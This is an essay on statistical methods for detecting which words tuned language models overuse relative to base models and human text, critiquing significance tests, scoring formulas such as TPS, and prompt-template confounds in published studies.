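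Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, ran a larger version. They split 400 samples of British fiction at random into two halves, 500 times, and tested 3,302 words after each split. With a sound test, 5% of the splits should give a p-value below 0.05, 10% below 0.10, and so on. The p-values clearly departed from this pattern for 57.6% of the words with chi-square and 65% with G², but for only 3.6% with two tests that use one frequency per text, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test and a bootstrap test. Chi-square and G² did badly because words cluster within texts. When the researchers assigned individual words to the halves at random instead of whole texts, chi-square no longer gave p-values that were too small, and G² did so for only 3.9% of the words.

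One example is the name "Matilda", which is almost three times as frequent in fiction by men as in fiction by women. It occurs 577 times, and a chi-square test of the difference gives a p-value below 0.0001. But only five of the 409 texts contain the name, and one of them, by a man, contains it 408 times. The bootstrap test gives a p-value of 0.78.

Kilgarriff concluded that significance tests are rarely useful for large corpora, because no two corpora are exactly alike and enough data will always reveal a difference. Koplenig (2019) argues that linguists should abandon the tests altogether, since their corpora are not random samples of a language. Lijffijt and colleagues instead blame the assumption that words occur independently, and they keep the tests that use texts as the unit of analysis.

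Koplenig's objection applies less to language models, because their answers are random draws from a known distribution, although researchers seldom choose prompts at random from everything that users might ask. Kilgarriff's point still applies fully, because tuning changes a model's weights and so probably changes almost every word's probability at least slightly. A large enough sample would then flag nearly the whole vocabulary, and most of those flags would be correct but uninteresting. Researchers can get a more useful list by requiring a minimum size of change, such as a log ratio whose entire confidence interval lies above 0.5.

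### The "radar" case

Correcting for many tests does little about clustering, as the word "radar" in Juzek and Ward's list shows. Its reconstructed counts, 29 against one, give a G² of about 31, or a p-value of about 3 in 100 million. The Bonferroni limit for 50,000 words is 1 in a million, so "radar" passes, and it would still pass with a vocabulary of 1.5 million words.

Yet the uses came from a few abstracts about radar, a topic that only the tuned model wrote about. The difference may reflect a real change, in that the tuned model follows its prompt more closely, but it is not evidence that tuning made the model more likely to use the word regardless of topic.

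A Bonferroni correction would also have removed better candidates. On the same reconstruction, "multifaceted" (which the tagging software listed as a verb, "multifacete") occurred 21 times against one, and "necessitate" 17 times against one. Both are more plausible assistant habits, but their G² values, about 21 and 16, are below the limit for 50,000 words. A stricter limit would discard even more words like these before it removed "radar".

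Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, explains why no single threshold can solve the problem. Clustering inflates each word's score by a different amount, so two words with the same G² can differ greatly in how likely that score is to arise by chance.

Juzek and Ward suggest a larger corpus as a remedy. Adding new abstracts would help, although they would also bring in new topics for the tuned model to pick up. More continuations of the same abstracts would only produce more mentions of radar. "Theanine" (a compound found in tea) and "flake" are also on the list, each with about 19 occurrences against one. They look like the same kind of artefact, although Juzek and Ward do not trace them.

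### Shuffling and resampling whole prompts

The remedy is to make the prompt the unit of analysis. For two models that answered the same prompts, the natural test is a paired permutation test. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes its core step, which is to swap two models' outputs for the same input at random. If the models don't differ, the swaps should make no difference to the result. Applied to words, the procedure is as follows:

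1. Compute the difference between the two models' rates for every word.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On heads, swap the two models' answers to it. If each model gave several answers, swap them all together.
3. Recompute the difference for every word.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one, in either direction.
5. Add one to that count and divide by the number of repeats plus one. The result is the p-value.

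Juzek and Ward do not report how many abstracts were about radar. Suppose that three prompts produced all 29 uses and that one of the three also produced the base model's single use. Only the coin tosses for those three prompts affect the result, and they have eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight, the real arrangement and its mirror image, give a difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.25, compared with 0.00000003 from G². If the 29 uses had instead come from 29 separate prompts, and the base model's use from another, the p-value would have been about 0.00000006, and the word would belong on the list.

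Mildenberger's version shuffles whole documents between the two corpora, which suits unrelated texts. He also suggests shuffling only within groups, such as tweets with tweets and newspaper articles with newspaper articles. Swapping outputs within each prompt makes these groups as small as possible, with one group per prompt. His test assumes that texts in one corpus are not systematically longer than those in the other. If the tuned model writes much longer answers, a shuffled comparison of raw counts will flag words merely because there is more text.

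Permutation p-values still need a correction for the number of words, and this requires many shuffles. With N shuffles, Mildenberger's method can produce a two-sided p-value no smaller than 2/(N + 1), so reaching Bonferroni's limit for 50,000 words takes about two million shuffles. He recommends a short run on the whole vocabulary, followed by a long run on the words that still look promising. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs fewer shuffles when many words have changed. For 800 words to pass, the p-value at rank 800 must be at most 0.0008, which 2,500 shuffles can reach.

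Bootstrapping complements the permutation test by giving a range for the size of the change. A program draws as many prompts as the study contains, with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others are left out. It recomputes the difference using both models' answers to each drawn prompt, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In the example with three radar prompts, about 5% of the resamples would contain none of them, so the interval would extend to zero.

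Lijffijt and colleagues resample the texts of each corpus separately. When both models answer the same prompts, it is better to resample each pair of answers together, because much of the variation comes from the topic and affects both models. The bootstrap interval will be too narrow if the base model never used a word, because every resample will also show zero uses.

Tests that treat each prompt as one observation are already common for measures other than word frequency. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of copyright, used a paired Wilcoxon test to compare models on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. Each prompt contributed one pair of similarity scores, so a single answer full of copied phrases could not count as dozens of findings.

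### Comparing a model with itself

Another approach counts false alarms directly. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which checks whether an online service is running the model it advertises, includes a simple algorithm that repeatedly draws two samples from the same model and computes the difference between them to estimate how large a difference chance alone produces.

To estimate false alarms in a vocabulary comparison, one can generate two new sets of answers from the base model and run the whole analysis on them as if they came from different checkpoints. Every word it flags is a false alarm, because both sets come from the same model. If this check flags 300 words and the comparison between the tuned and base models flags 800, about 300 of the 800 may be false alarms. The tuned model needs the same check, because its answers may cluster differently.

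This control would have missed that "radar" was a false alarm if both sets had used the same prompts, because the tuned model would have written about radar both times and the two counts would have been similar. To detect that kind of false alarm, the two sets must come from different prompts, as in the random splits by Kilgarriff and by Lijffijt and colleagues. One set might then contain most of the radar abstracts and the other few or none.

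Repeating the same prompts shows how much the results depend on the random sampling of outputs, while splitting the prompts also shows how much they depend on which prompts the study included. The split overstates the noise in a paired comparison, where both models are given the same topics, so its count of false alarms is a pessimistic estimate.

### Finding words on one half and measuring them on the other

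Even when a change is real, the search that found it tends to overestimate its size. Words rank at the top partly because their frequency really changed and partly by chance, so the measured change will usually be smaller in a new sample of outputs.

If both models use each of 10,000 words at the same rate, with four expected occurrences per word in each corpus, about seven of the words will by chance appear at least ten times in the tuned corpus and at most once in the base corpus. Their observed counts will be at least ten times higher in the tuned corpus, but in new answers their average counts would be equal.

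Rare words are the most likely to be false alarms. Sorting by percentage increase favours words whose base count happened to be low, so a new sample from the base model would probably contain several of the words on Juzek and Ward's list more often than the first did. The same problem occurs in medicine, where a survey of journals cited by Benjamini and Hochberg found that ignoring multiple comparisons tends to exaggerate the reported differences between treatments.

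Researchers can solve this problem by randomly splitting the prompts in half before looking at any results. They search the first half for interesting words, using any measures and thresholds they like. They then use only the second half to estimate how much those words changed, bootstrapping by prompt to get confidence intervals. The second half also needs a much smaller correction for multiple comparisons. If the search produced 50 words, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.001 instead of 0.000001. However, each step uses only half the prompts, so it may miss changes in rare words.

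The answers must be split by prompt. If each prompt has 16 answers and eight go into each half, the radar prompts will be in both halves and "radar" will seem to replicate.

Reusing one model's answers in two comparisons causes a similar problem. Juzek and Ward report that the tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and that 813 of these were also significantly more frequent in its answers than in the original human abstracts. Both comparisons use the same tuned answers, so a word that was frequent in them by luck would be more likely to be flagged in both. The agreement helps show how the model differs from people, but it is weaker evidence against false alarms than agreement on a new set of tuned answers would be.

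### Four em dashes

Small samples have the opposite weakness, because a real change can look the same as no change. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten topics. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned model produced none in 9,241. Freeburg concludes that the base model has a small latent tendency to use em dashes and that tuning eliminated it.

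If the two models used em dashes at the same rate, each of the four em dashes would have a 47% chance of appearing in the base model's text, which makes up 47% of the total. The chance that all four would appear there is 0.47⁴, or about 5%. Doubling this one-sided figure, as is usual, to allow for a change in either direction gives about 10%.

Even that assumes the four dashes are independent, but writers often use em dashes in pairs around an aside. With two independent pairs, the one-sided chance would be 22%. A permutation test by topic is stricter still. Its one-sided p-value would be 1/16, or 6%, if the four dashes were in four different essays, and 1/2 if they were all in one essay, so four dashes could not reach the 5% level however they were arranged.

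Even with no dashes in 9,241 words, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per 1,000 words at 95% confidence. The base model's four dashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.13 to 1.25 per 1,000, so the two ranges overlap.

In Freeburg's main experiment, the tuned model produced no em dashes in roughly 10,000 further words of unconstrained essays, which supports a low rate. Adding these words lowers the one-sided chance from 5% to about 0.8%, ignoring the clustering and the different setup (the comparison with the base model used a compressed copy on a local computer). A decrease is therefore likely, but its size depends on the base model's rate, for which the evidence is still only four dashes. Freeburg notes that individual samples vary a lot and calls for larger replications.

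The same comparison found 28 markdown features, such as headings and bullet points, in the base model's essays and five in the tuned model's. This difference may be less reliable than it looks, because a long bulleted list in one essay could account for most of the 28.

Freeburg had an advantage over a vocabulary search because the em dash was already notorious, so it required one test instead of 50,000. In a search of the whole vocabulary, with equal amounts of text from each model, it would have taken about 20 dashes from the base model and none from the other to pass Bonferroni's limit, even with a one-sided test. At the base model's observed rate, that would require about 41,000 words from each model.

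### How an analyst's choices add more tests

There are often more tests than words, because every analysis involves choices that could reasonably have been made differently. Juzek and Ward dropped abstracts of fewer than 40 words, cut off continuations at twice the length of the input, and had GPT-4o remove commentary and repeated sentences. They grouped word forms under a dictionary form, or lemma, separated them by part of speech, and filtered the results with a chi-square test. Each step is sensible, but each can add a word to the list or remove one.

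Suppose an analyst tries two ways of grouping words, three minimum frequencies, two cleaning methods and two tests, for a total of 24 analyses of the same data. If the analyses were independent, an unchanged word would pass the 5% level in at least one of them 71% of the time. They overlap heavily, so the real figure is much lower, but it is still above 5%. A correction for testing 50,000 words does not account for trying several analyses. An analyst can raise the false alarm rate this way without intending to mislead, for instance by adjusting the cleaning until the list "looks right".

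Grouping can also make one word count as two findings. The top two entries on Juzek and Ward's list are "nuanced" as an adjective and "nuance" as a verb. The verb rarely appears in scientific prose except as "nuanced", so the tagging software has probably split one word into two entries. If a tagger makes such errors more often in one model's text than in the other's, it can create a difference in the counts even when both models use the word equally often.

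Narrowing the list of words before the test hides comparisons from the correction. The standard R software bases its correction on the number of words it receives in one run, so that run should include every candidate, according to R Documentation. If an analyst submits only 100 promising words, the software corrects for 100 tests, even though the analyst looked through thousands of words to pick them.

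It is safest to make these choices on a separate set of prompts and then keep them fixed. Where that is impossible, the same-model comparison should repeat every step, including the cleaning and any search for a good threshold. If the analyst tried 24 versions on the real comparison and kept the one with the most striking list, they should do the same on the same-model comparison, so that its count of false alarms includes those caused by the selection.

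## Which words do tuned models overuse, and were they overused before tuning?

By early 2024, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" had become far more common in scientific abstracts, and most observers blamed chatbots. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched systematically for such words. They found about 7,300 words whose frequency in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, rose significantly between 2020 and 2024. Starting with the steepest rises, they excluded words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones. When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote new versions of abstracts from 2020, it used 21 of those 50 words significantly more than people did.

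The training data were an unlikely source of the overuse, because the overused words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and preprint abstracts than in ChatGPT's output. Juzek and Ward had no untuned ChatGPT to test, so they measured how well the base and chat versions of Llama 2 predicted human and ChatGPT abstracts, using a score on which lower is better. The base model did slightly better on human abstracts (1.616) than on ChatGPT's (1.633). The chat model did clearly better on ChatGPT's (0.886, against 1.051). Tuning had evidently moved Llama towards ChatGPT's way of writing, but the scores are for whole abstracts, so we can't tell from them whether the difference came from words like "delve" or from something else, such as sentence structure.

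### One model before and after tuning

Juzek and Ward (2025), the source of the "nuanced" and "radar" counts, had Llama 3.2 3B and its tuned version continue PubMed abstracts from 2020, then compared how often each used individual words. The steepest rises after tuning include "nuanced", "firstly", "underscore", "reliance" (from 1.2 to 40.1 uses per million words) and "generalizability" (from 2.4 to 78.5). Earlier studies had named 32 words as typical of chatbots, including "delve" and "meticulous", and 28 of these are on the list of words that rose.

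Almost all the words that rose from base to tuned (813 of 814) were also significantly more frequent after tuning than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Tuning therefore did more than raise any words the base model had used less often than people do to the human rate.

This still doesn't show whether the base model already overused them. A word that occurs 5 times per 10,000 words in human text, 8 times in the base model's and 12 times in the tuned model's could pass both tests. This hardly matters for the words at the top of the list, which the base model used only once or a few times in over a million words, but it remains unclear whether the base model overused words further down. The list also omits any word that the base model overused and tuning left alone, because its rate didn't rise.

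### Choosing the human reference

Answering this question properly requires separate continuations of every prompt by a person, the base model and the tuned model. The human text has to predate ChatGPT. According to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), 89% of open-access biomedical papers had an excess of chatbot vocabulary by the end of 2025. A reference corpus from that year would contain many of the words under study, which would make a model's overuse look smaller than it is.

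Base models can also pick up words from other models' output. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, included OpenAI's older davinci-002 because they could not rule out that newer base models had trained on such output. If a base model learned "delve" from web pages that ChatGPT wrote, comparing it with its tuned version will make the habit seem to come from pretraining, although it may have begun when another company tuned its model.

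Milička and colleagues also note that a person's style varies within a text. They split English texts in two, gave models the first 500 words to continue, and scored everything on six stylistic scales. On the scale that runs from involved, conversational prose to dense, informational prose, the human second parts scored 1.5 points lower on average than the first parts. They therefore measure how far each model departs from the human text in units based on the difference between the two human parts. The PubMed studies have no such baseline, so a reader can't tell how a gap of a few percentage points compares with ordinary variation among human authors.

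### Counting windows

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) made the three-way comparison on a larger scale in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*. They drew 42,000 PubMed abstracts, 4,200 from each year from 2012 to 2021, and split each at the sentence boundary nearest its middle. The base and tuned versions of six models (Falcon-3 7B, Gemma-3 4B, Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo-2 7B and Yi-1.5 6B) then continued each first half.

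Instead of counting every use of a word, they take a window of 50 words and punctuation marks from each continuation and record only whether the word occurs in it. The window's relative position is random but the same for all three continuations of a prompt. If one continuation is too short, they drop the prompt. A word's windowed prevalence is, with a small adjustment that keeps it from being exactly 0 or 1:

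ℓ = (c + ½) / (R + 1)

Here c is the number of windows containing the word and R is the number of prompts.

The fixed windows keep repetition and answer length from distorting the counts, but they discard the rest of each text. *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), a companion paper on the same six families, reduced that loss by averaging four windows per text.

The Lexical Alignment Score (LAS) of a word is the share of the model's windows that contain it minus the share of human windows that contain it. A word in 18% of model windows and 10% of human windows scores 0.08. Positive scores mean overuse and negative scores mean underuse.

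### What tuning added, kept and removed

The results averaged over the six families are more varied than those in the Llama list. The table shows how many percentage points each word's prevalence was above the human level. If a word is missing from a published ranking, its score is at most the lowest score in that ranking.

| Word | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| these | 2.2 | 16.2 |
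| furthermore | at most 2.0 | 7.7 |
| additionally | at most 2.0 | 7.4 |
| highlight (verb) | at most 2.0 | 5.9 |
| crucial | at most 2.0 | 5.3 |
| suggest | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| the | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| that (conjunction) | 12.7 | 6.5 |
| result (noun) | 13.2 | at most 4.4 |
| also | 9.4 | at most 4.4 |
| significantly | 4.8 | at most 4.4 |

Tuning added all or nearly all of the overuse of "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial". "Suggest" ranks first among the tuned models' overused content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), but the base models overused it just as much. A study that compared only tuned models with people would probably attribute this overuse to tuning. Tuning reduced the base models' overuse of several words, including "result" and "also", by half or more.

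The words in each group tend to occur together. "Result", "that", "than" and "significantly" are typical of sentences that report findings, such as "the results showed that the rate was significantly higher than in the control group". "These", "finding", "highlight", "potential" and "further research", which rank high for the tuned models, are typical of the sentences that close an abstract. Part of the difference may therefore come from tuned models reaching the conclusions sooner, rather than from their using different words for the same content. Comparing only concluding sentences from all three sources would test this. The decoding method, which always selected each model's most probable next token, may also partly explain the base models' stock phrases.

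Averages also hide differences between families. The base models' excess for "suggest" ranges from 5.3 points in Falcon-3 to 12.2 in Yi-1.5.

### A score for newly added overuse

To pick out what tuning contributed, both papers use the Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS). If H, B and I are a word's prevalence in the human, base and tuned (instruct) windows, then:

TPS = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

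The first term is the tuned model's lead over people or over the base model, whichever is smaller. The last term is a penalty for overuse already in the base model. Juzek and colleagues give the example of a word that appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of tuned windows. The leads are 0.10 and 0.08 and the penalty is 0.02, so the score is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06.

The words with the highest average scores are "to" before a verb (0.130), "these" (0.112) and "this" (0.085). The highest-scoring content words are "furthermore" (0.075), "such" (0.073), "research" (0.070) and "additionally" (0.065).

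The formula simplifies to two cases. If the base model uses the word no more than people do, the smaller lead is I − H and the penalty is zero, so the score is I − H. If the base model uses it more than people do, the smaller lead is I − B and the penalty is B − H, so the score is I − 2B + H. In the example, that is 20 − 24 + 10 = 6 points.

Some invented words show what follows from this. All figures are percentages of windows or percentage points.

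| People | Base | Tuned | Change made by tuning | Tuned minus people | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 11 | +9 | +1 | +1 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 | +8 | +10 | +6 |
| 10 | 18 | 20 | +2 | +10 | −6 |
| 10 | 18 | 18 | 0 | +8 | −8 |

In the top row, tuning raises the use of a word from far below the human level to just above it. This is the largest change in the table, but it scores 1 point, the same as a word that tuning barely affected, because 8 of the 9 points only brought the model up to the human level. That is reasonable for a measure of newly added overuse, but the score doesn't show how much tuning changed the word's use overall.

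For the same increase in use, the score is lower for words that the base model already overused. In the paper's example, tuning raised overuse from 2 points to 10, an increase of 8, but the score is 6. The formula subtracts the base model's excess twice, once through I − B and again through the penalty. If that excess is large enough, the score is negative even when tuning increased the word's use, as in the row where the base figure is 18 and the tuned figure is 20. "Suggest" is a real case. Its average excess was 9.6 points before tuning and 9.3 after, so its score is about −0.10 although tuning hardly changed its use. A negative score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that tuning made a word less common.

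The published scores also don't quite fit the formula. TPS should never exceed the tuned model's LAS, because it equals that LAS minus a quantity that can't be negative. Yet "to" before a verb has a TPS of 0.130 and an LAS of 0.123, and "this" has 0.085 and 0.078. The two scores may exclude different prompts, or negative values may have been replaced with zero before averaging. The discrepancies are small compared with the highest scores but larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring words in the ranking.

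H, B and I together show whether tuning introduced the overuse of a word, increased it or corrected underuse. TPS helps search a whole vocabulary for candidate words, but it can't replace those three figures.

### Closer to people overall, but not in content words

Both scores also extend to whole texts. The program looks up the score of every word in a text, squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root. Using LAS, Juzek and colleagues obtained these figures for 8,400 further abstracts:

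| Family | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3 | 0.0346 | 0.0306 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.0332 | 0.0326 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.0331 | 0.0338 |
| Mistral | 0.0333 | 0.0320 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.0345 | 0.0317 |
| Yi-1.5 | 0.0329 | 0.0304 |

In the paper, a lower figure is taken to mean usage closer to that of humans. By that measure, tuning brought five of the six families, all but Llama, closer to human usage. This is surprising given the complaints about "delve", but it fits the word lists, which show that tuning removed much of the base models' overuse of "result", "that" and "also".

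When the researchers counted only content words, the tuned models' advantage shrank in two families and reversed in the other four. Chatbots' reputation for odd vocabulary rests on content words, so the two results are compatible: a tuned model's overall mix of words can be closer to human writing even if its choice of adjectives and verbs is further from it.

The overall result is less secure than "five out of six" suggests. The human continuations score 0.0304, not zero, because people also use the words on which models deviate. The relevant measure is therefore how far a model scores above the human score, and for Gemma and Llama the gap between base and tuned is only 0.0006 or 0.0007. Tuning lowered the average over the six families at all three window sizes tested, but the size of the drop varied about sixfold. With windows of 50, the average fell from 0.0336 to 0.0319, but with windows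 of 40 it fell only from 0.0357 to 0.0354. (The paper prints these averages ten times too large.)

Overlap with the training data probably doesn't explain the result. The pretraining data very likely included many of these abstracts, which the paper notes could make the base models in particular look more human. That would put the tuned models at a disadvantage, but they still came out ahead in most families.

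For TPS, Ming and colleagues divide the tuned model's whole-text score by the base model's. The ratio is above 1 in all six families, including 1.73 for Falcon-3, 1.42 for OLMo-2, 1.41 for Gemma-3 and 1.19 for Llama-3.1. At least when only upward shifts count, a ratio above 1 is almost certain, because a word gets a positive score only if the tuned model used it in more windows than the base model did. Two batches of output from one model would probably also give a ratio slightly above 1. The differences between families are more informative, and they suggest that Llama, on which Juzek and Ward based their study, is a mild case.

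### Common words, rare words

Function words such as "to" and "these" top both rankings partly because both scores measure differences in prevalence. Like differences in rate, these favour common words. If "nuanced" occurred as often as it does in the tuned Llama 3.2's output, it would appear in at most 0.26% of 50-word windows, so its LAS could not exceed 0.0026, about a sixtieth of the score for "these".

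Very common words also get lower scores, because they already occur in most windows. If words occurred independently, a 20% increase in frequency would take a word that makes up 1% of text from 39.5% of windows to 45.3%, a rise of almost 6 points. The rise would be about 3 points for a word that makes up 5% of text, as "the" roughly does, and 0.1 points for one that makes up 0.01%. The scores are therefore most sensitive to fairly common words, which makes them suitable for studying how much of a text tuning changed, but not for finding telltale words.

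Juzek and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest a ratio as the alternative. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, used one. GPT-4.1-mini continued up to 100,000 news sentences per language, and he divided each word's prevalence in the model's text by its prevalence in the human text. To limit flukes, he required a word to occur in at least 20 model windows. Some of his English results show how much the choice matters:

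| Word | Human windows | Model windows | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| additionally | 0 | 421 | 843 | 0.4 |
| emphasize | 16 | 5,180 | 314 | 5.2 |
| revolutionize | 0 | 59 | 119 | 0.06 |
| personalize | 1 | 74 | 50 | 0.07 |

"Additionally" has the highest ratio, but the difference for "emphasize" is more than ten times as large. The human windows contained neither "additionally" nor "revolutionize", so the ratios for both words depend on the half occurrence that the method adds to each count.

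*Antislop* (2025) compares creative writing by models with human text and reports that Gemma 3 12B used some patterns up to 85,000 times as often as people. For single words, it compares the model's writing with a general list of word frequencies, not with human stories written from the same prompts. A word that is common in fiction but rare elsewhere would therefore look overused even if the model used it only as often as novelists do.

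Neither of these two studies includes a base model, so they can't show whether tuning caused the overuse they identify. They do show that the overused words differ between developers. Juzek found that GPT's ranking of English words had an agreement of 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some preferences are still widespread, such as verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight", which were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

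### How far to trust the rankings

Juzek and colleagues checked their overuse scores against three published lists of chatbot words. Their set of overused words contains all 8 words from one list, all 32 from another and 240 of 291 from the third. This shows that the method misses few known words, but any long enough set would include most of them too. Ming and colleagues report a more demanding check on the top of the TPS ranking, where 22 of the first 30 content words had already appeared in earlier studies. The other eight could be new discoveries or mistakes.

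The rankings also held up when the researchers changed the window size and used four other random seeds. Those checks only vary which part of each continuation the program reads, so they don't show how much a word's score would change with different abstracts. Neither paper gives a margin of error for individual words.

With about 40,000 prompts, and treating the three sources as independent, the score of 0.06 in the worked example has a rough 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.068. TPS is noisier than a plain difference between two models because the formula doubles B, and with it the error B contributes. An excess as large as that of "furthermore" is far too large to be chance, but the order of the lower half of the published top 20 means little, because those ten scores all lie between 0.052 and 0.061. Resampling whole prompts would give a proper interval for every word. For averages over six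 families, the spread between families matters at least as much as this sampling error.

Although the score has "preference" in its name, it can't show whether a word's overuse came from preference training. Both papers compare only a base model with a finished one. Ming and colleagues use "preference learning" broadly for alignment procedures after pretraining, and they list among the limitations that the score can't separate instruction tuning from preference optimisation. A model could have picked up "furthermore" by imitating example answers, without any rater having preferred it.

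The same windows would work on OLMo-2's intermediate checkpoints, but TPS could not be used to divide the change among the stages. For example, a word might appear in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's, 16% after supervised fine-tuning, and 20% after preference tuning. Each stage adds 4 percentage points, but the first scores +2 and the second −2, while the whole change scores +6.

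## Could the prompt or the decoding settings have caused the difference?

In the PubMed study that found tuned models overusing "furthermore" and "these", the base and tuned models received different prompts. Juzek and colleagues gave each base model only the first half of an abstract. They gave each tuned model the half-abstract as a user message, after a system message (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) telling it to reply only with the continuation, without a preface. The differences in word use therefore reflect both the tuning and the change in prompt, and the study has no run that separates the two.

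Differences caused by the prompt are hard to avoid because no prompt is equally natural for a base model and a tuned one. A tuned model normally receives its input in a chat template, the markers and system message wrapped around a user's text. A base model has no template of its own, and its training data may have contained few such markers.

### Four ways to prompt two checkpoints

| Prompt | What it holds fixed | What it distorts |
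|---|---|---|
| The same bare text for both | Every token the models read | The tuned model works outside its usual format |
| The same chat template for both | Every token the models read | The base model may not cope with the markers |
| Worked examples for the base model, a template for the tuned one | The task and the form of the answer | The examples influence the base model's answers |
| Each model's usual format | The conditions of normal use | Training and format change together |

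The most common option is to give each model its own prompt format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers to introspective questions and in 34% of the tuned model's. The base model received plain questions, while the tuned model received them in a chat template, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison mixes the effects of tuning and the template. Using the template for both models didn't solve this, because the base model produced gibberish with it.

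A template affects other base models less. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) ran every checkpoint with and without one and measured in logits how firmly each checkpoint held to an answer. One logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For most base models, the template moved the median by less than half a logit, which changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.65. The exception was the Llama 3.1 base, which became less firm by up to 1.3 logits, a factor of 3.7 in the odds. A base model may be able to choose between answers inside a template even if it could not write a long reply there, so each study has to test the template's effect on its own task.

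Few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples, show a base model what kind of answer should come next. They also make it answer immediately, whereas a tuned model in a chat may write something else first. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, gave base models two examples followed by "A:". With its default template, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B had a 0.99965 probability of starting with a marker that opens its reasoning instead of a number. For the comparison, the study therefore turned reasoning off and started the tuned models' replies with "Answer: ", so that base and tuned models had to give a number at the same position. The examples can still bias the result, since a base model may pick a number similar to those in the examples.

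Researchers can also match the wording when they cannot match the template. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) had to rephrase its questions without pronouns for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so it ran the tuned model on the rephrased questions too. It compared attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The ten early heads with the strongest effects in the tuned model averaged less than half that effect in the base model (0.051 against 0.116). The wording cannot explain that gap, although the template still could.

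In their earlier Llama study, Juzek and Ward gave both checkpoints the same request to continue an academic article, followed by an opening quotation mark and the half-abstract. Leaving the quotation open makes even a base model more likely to continue the abstract. But few web documents begin with such a request, so the prompt is less typical of the base model's training text than of the tuned model's.

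### A system message that changed with the checkpoint

Even when both checkpoints are tuned and have a template, the templates can differ, as Hou and Tang (2026) found in *Many Solutions, One Answer*. They gave models 72 logic puzzles, each with two, four or six solutions, and accepted any valid solution. They sampled 32 answers per puzzle and measured the share of valid answers that went to each puzzle's most frequent solution. In Olmo 3 7B Think, the reasoning branch of Olmo 3, this share was 64.4% after SFT, 70.2% after DPO and 70.1% after RLVR.

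DPO seems to have narrowed the answers by about 6 points, but the SFT checkpoint did not get the same prompt as the two later checkpoints. Its template inserts a default assistant message, while theirs insert a message that describes function calling and gives an empty list of functions. Hou and Tang used the same user text and sampling settings for all three and added no system message of their own.

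They then ran the SFT and DPO checkpoints with both messages. When both checkpoints had the same message, the DPO checkpoint's share averaged 1.7 points higher than the SFT checkpoint's, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.2. Switching to the later message on the same checkpoint raised the share by 4.2 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

In a design like this, the two average effects always add up to the original difference. Here they sum to 5.9 points, against an observed rise of 5.8. The system message therefore accounts for an estimated 70% or so of the apparent effect of DPO. A second measure, of how closely the answers followed a particular search order, shows the same pattern. It rose by about 8 points, of which 2.0 are associated with the checkpoint and 6.25 with the message.

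The experiment rules out crediting the whole rise to the change in weights, but it does not show that DPO had no effect. The interval still includes an increase of 4.2 points, which would be most of the original rise. The evidence for the message's effect also comes from a secondary comparison that Hou and Tang did not correct for multiple tests. Anyone who compares these two checkpoints using their default templates will face the same problem.

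Hou and Tang could not extend the comparison back to the base model. That model and two RL-Zero checkpoints gave valid answers to only 7–17% of requests, and 23–67% of their responses were still unfinished at the length limit after a retry. Analysing only the valid answers would have compared the base model's rare successes with nearly all of the tuned model's output (a similar problem arises when base models give invalid answers to opinion questions). We therefore know that the SFT checkpoint already favoured one solution, but not whether SFT caused this.

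### Reading a crossed design

Running every checkpoint with every prompt is called a crossed design. The invented figures below are the percentages of answers that contain each of two words.

| | SFT, old message | SFT, new message | DPO, old message | DPO, new message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 10 | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| Second word | 10 | 12 | 10 | 16 |

The two words behave differently, even though both rise from 10% to 16% when each checkpoint runs only with its own message. DPO also has the same average effect on both words (2 points), as does the message (4 points).

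For the first word, DPO adds 2 points with either message, and the new message adds 4 points at either checkpoint. These are main effects, and the total is simply their sum. For the second word, DPO adds nothing with the old message and 4 points with the new one. That is an interaction, and its size is the difference between the two DPO effects:

(16 − 12) − (10 − 10) = 4

No single number describes how much DPO added for the second word, so a study should report all four cells as well as the averages.

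Interactions are also harder to detect. If the cells are about equally noisy, the margin of error for the interaction is twice that for an average effect, and estimating it as precisely takes about four times as many prompts. Hou and Tang's margin of error for the checkpoint effect was about 2.5 points. For an interaction, it would have been about 5 points, almost as large as the rise they were trying to explain.

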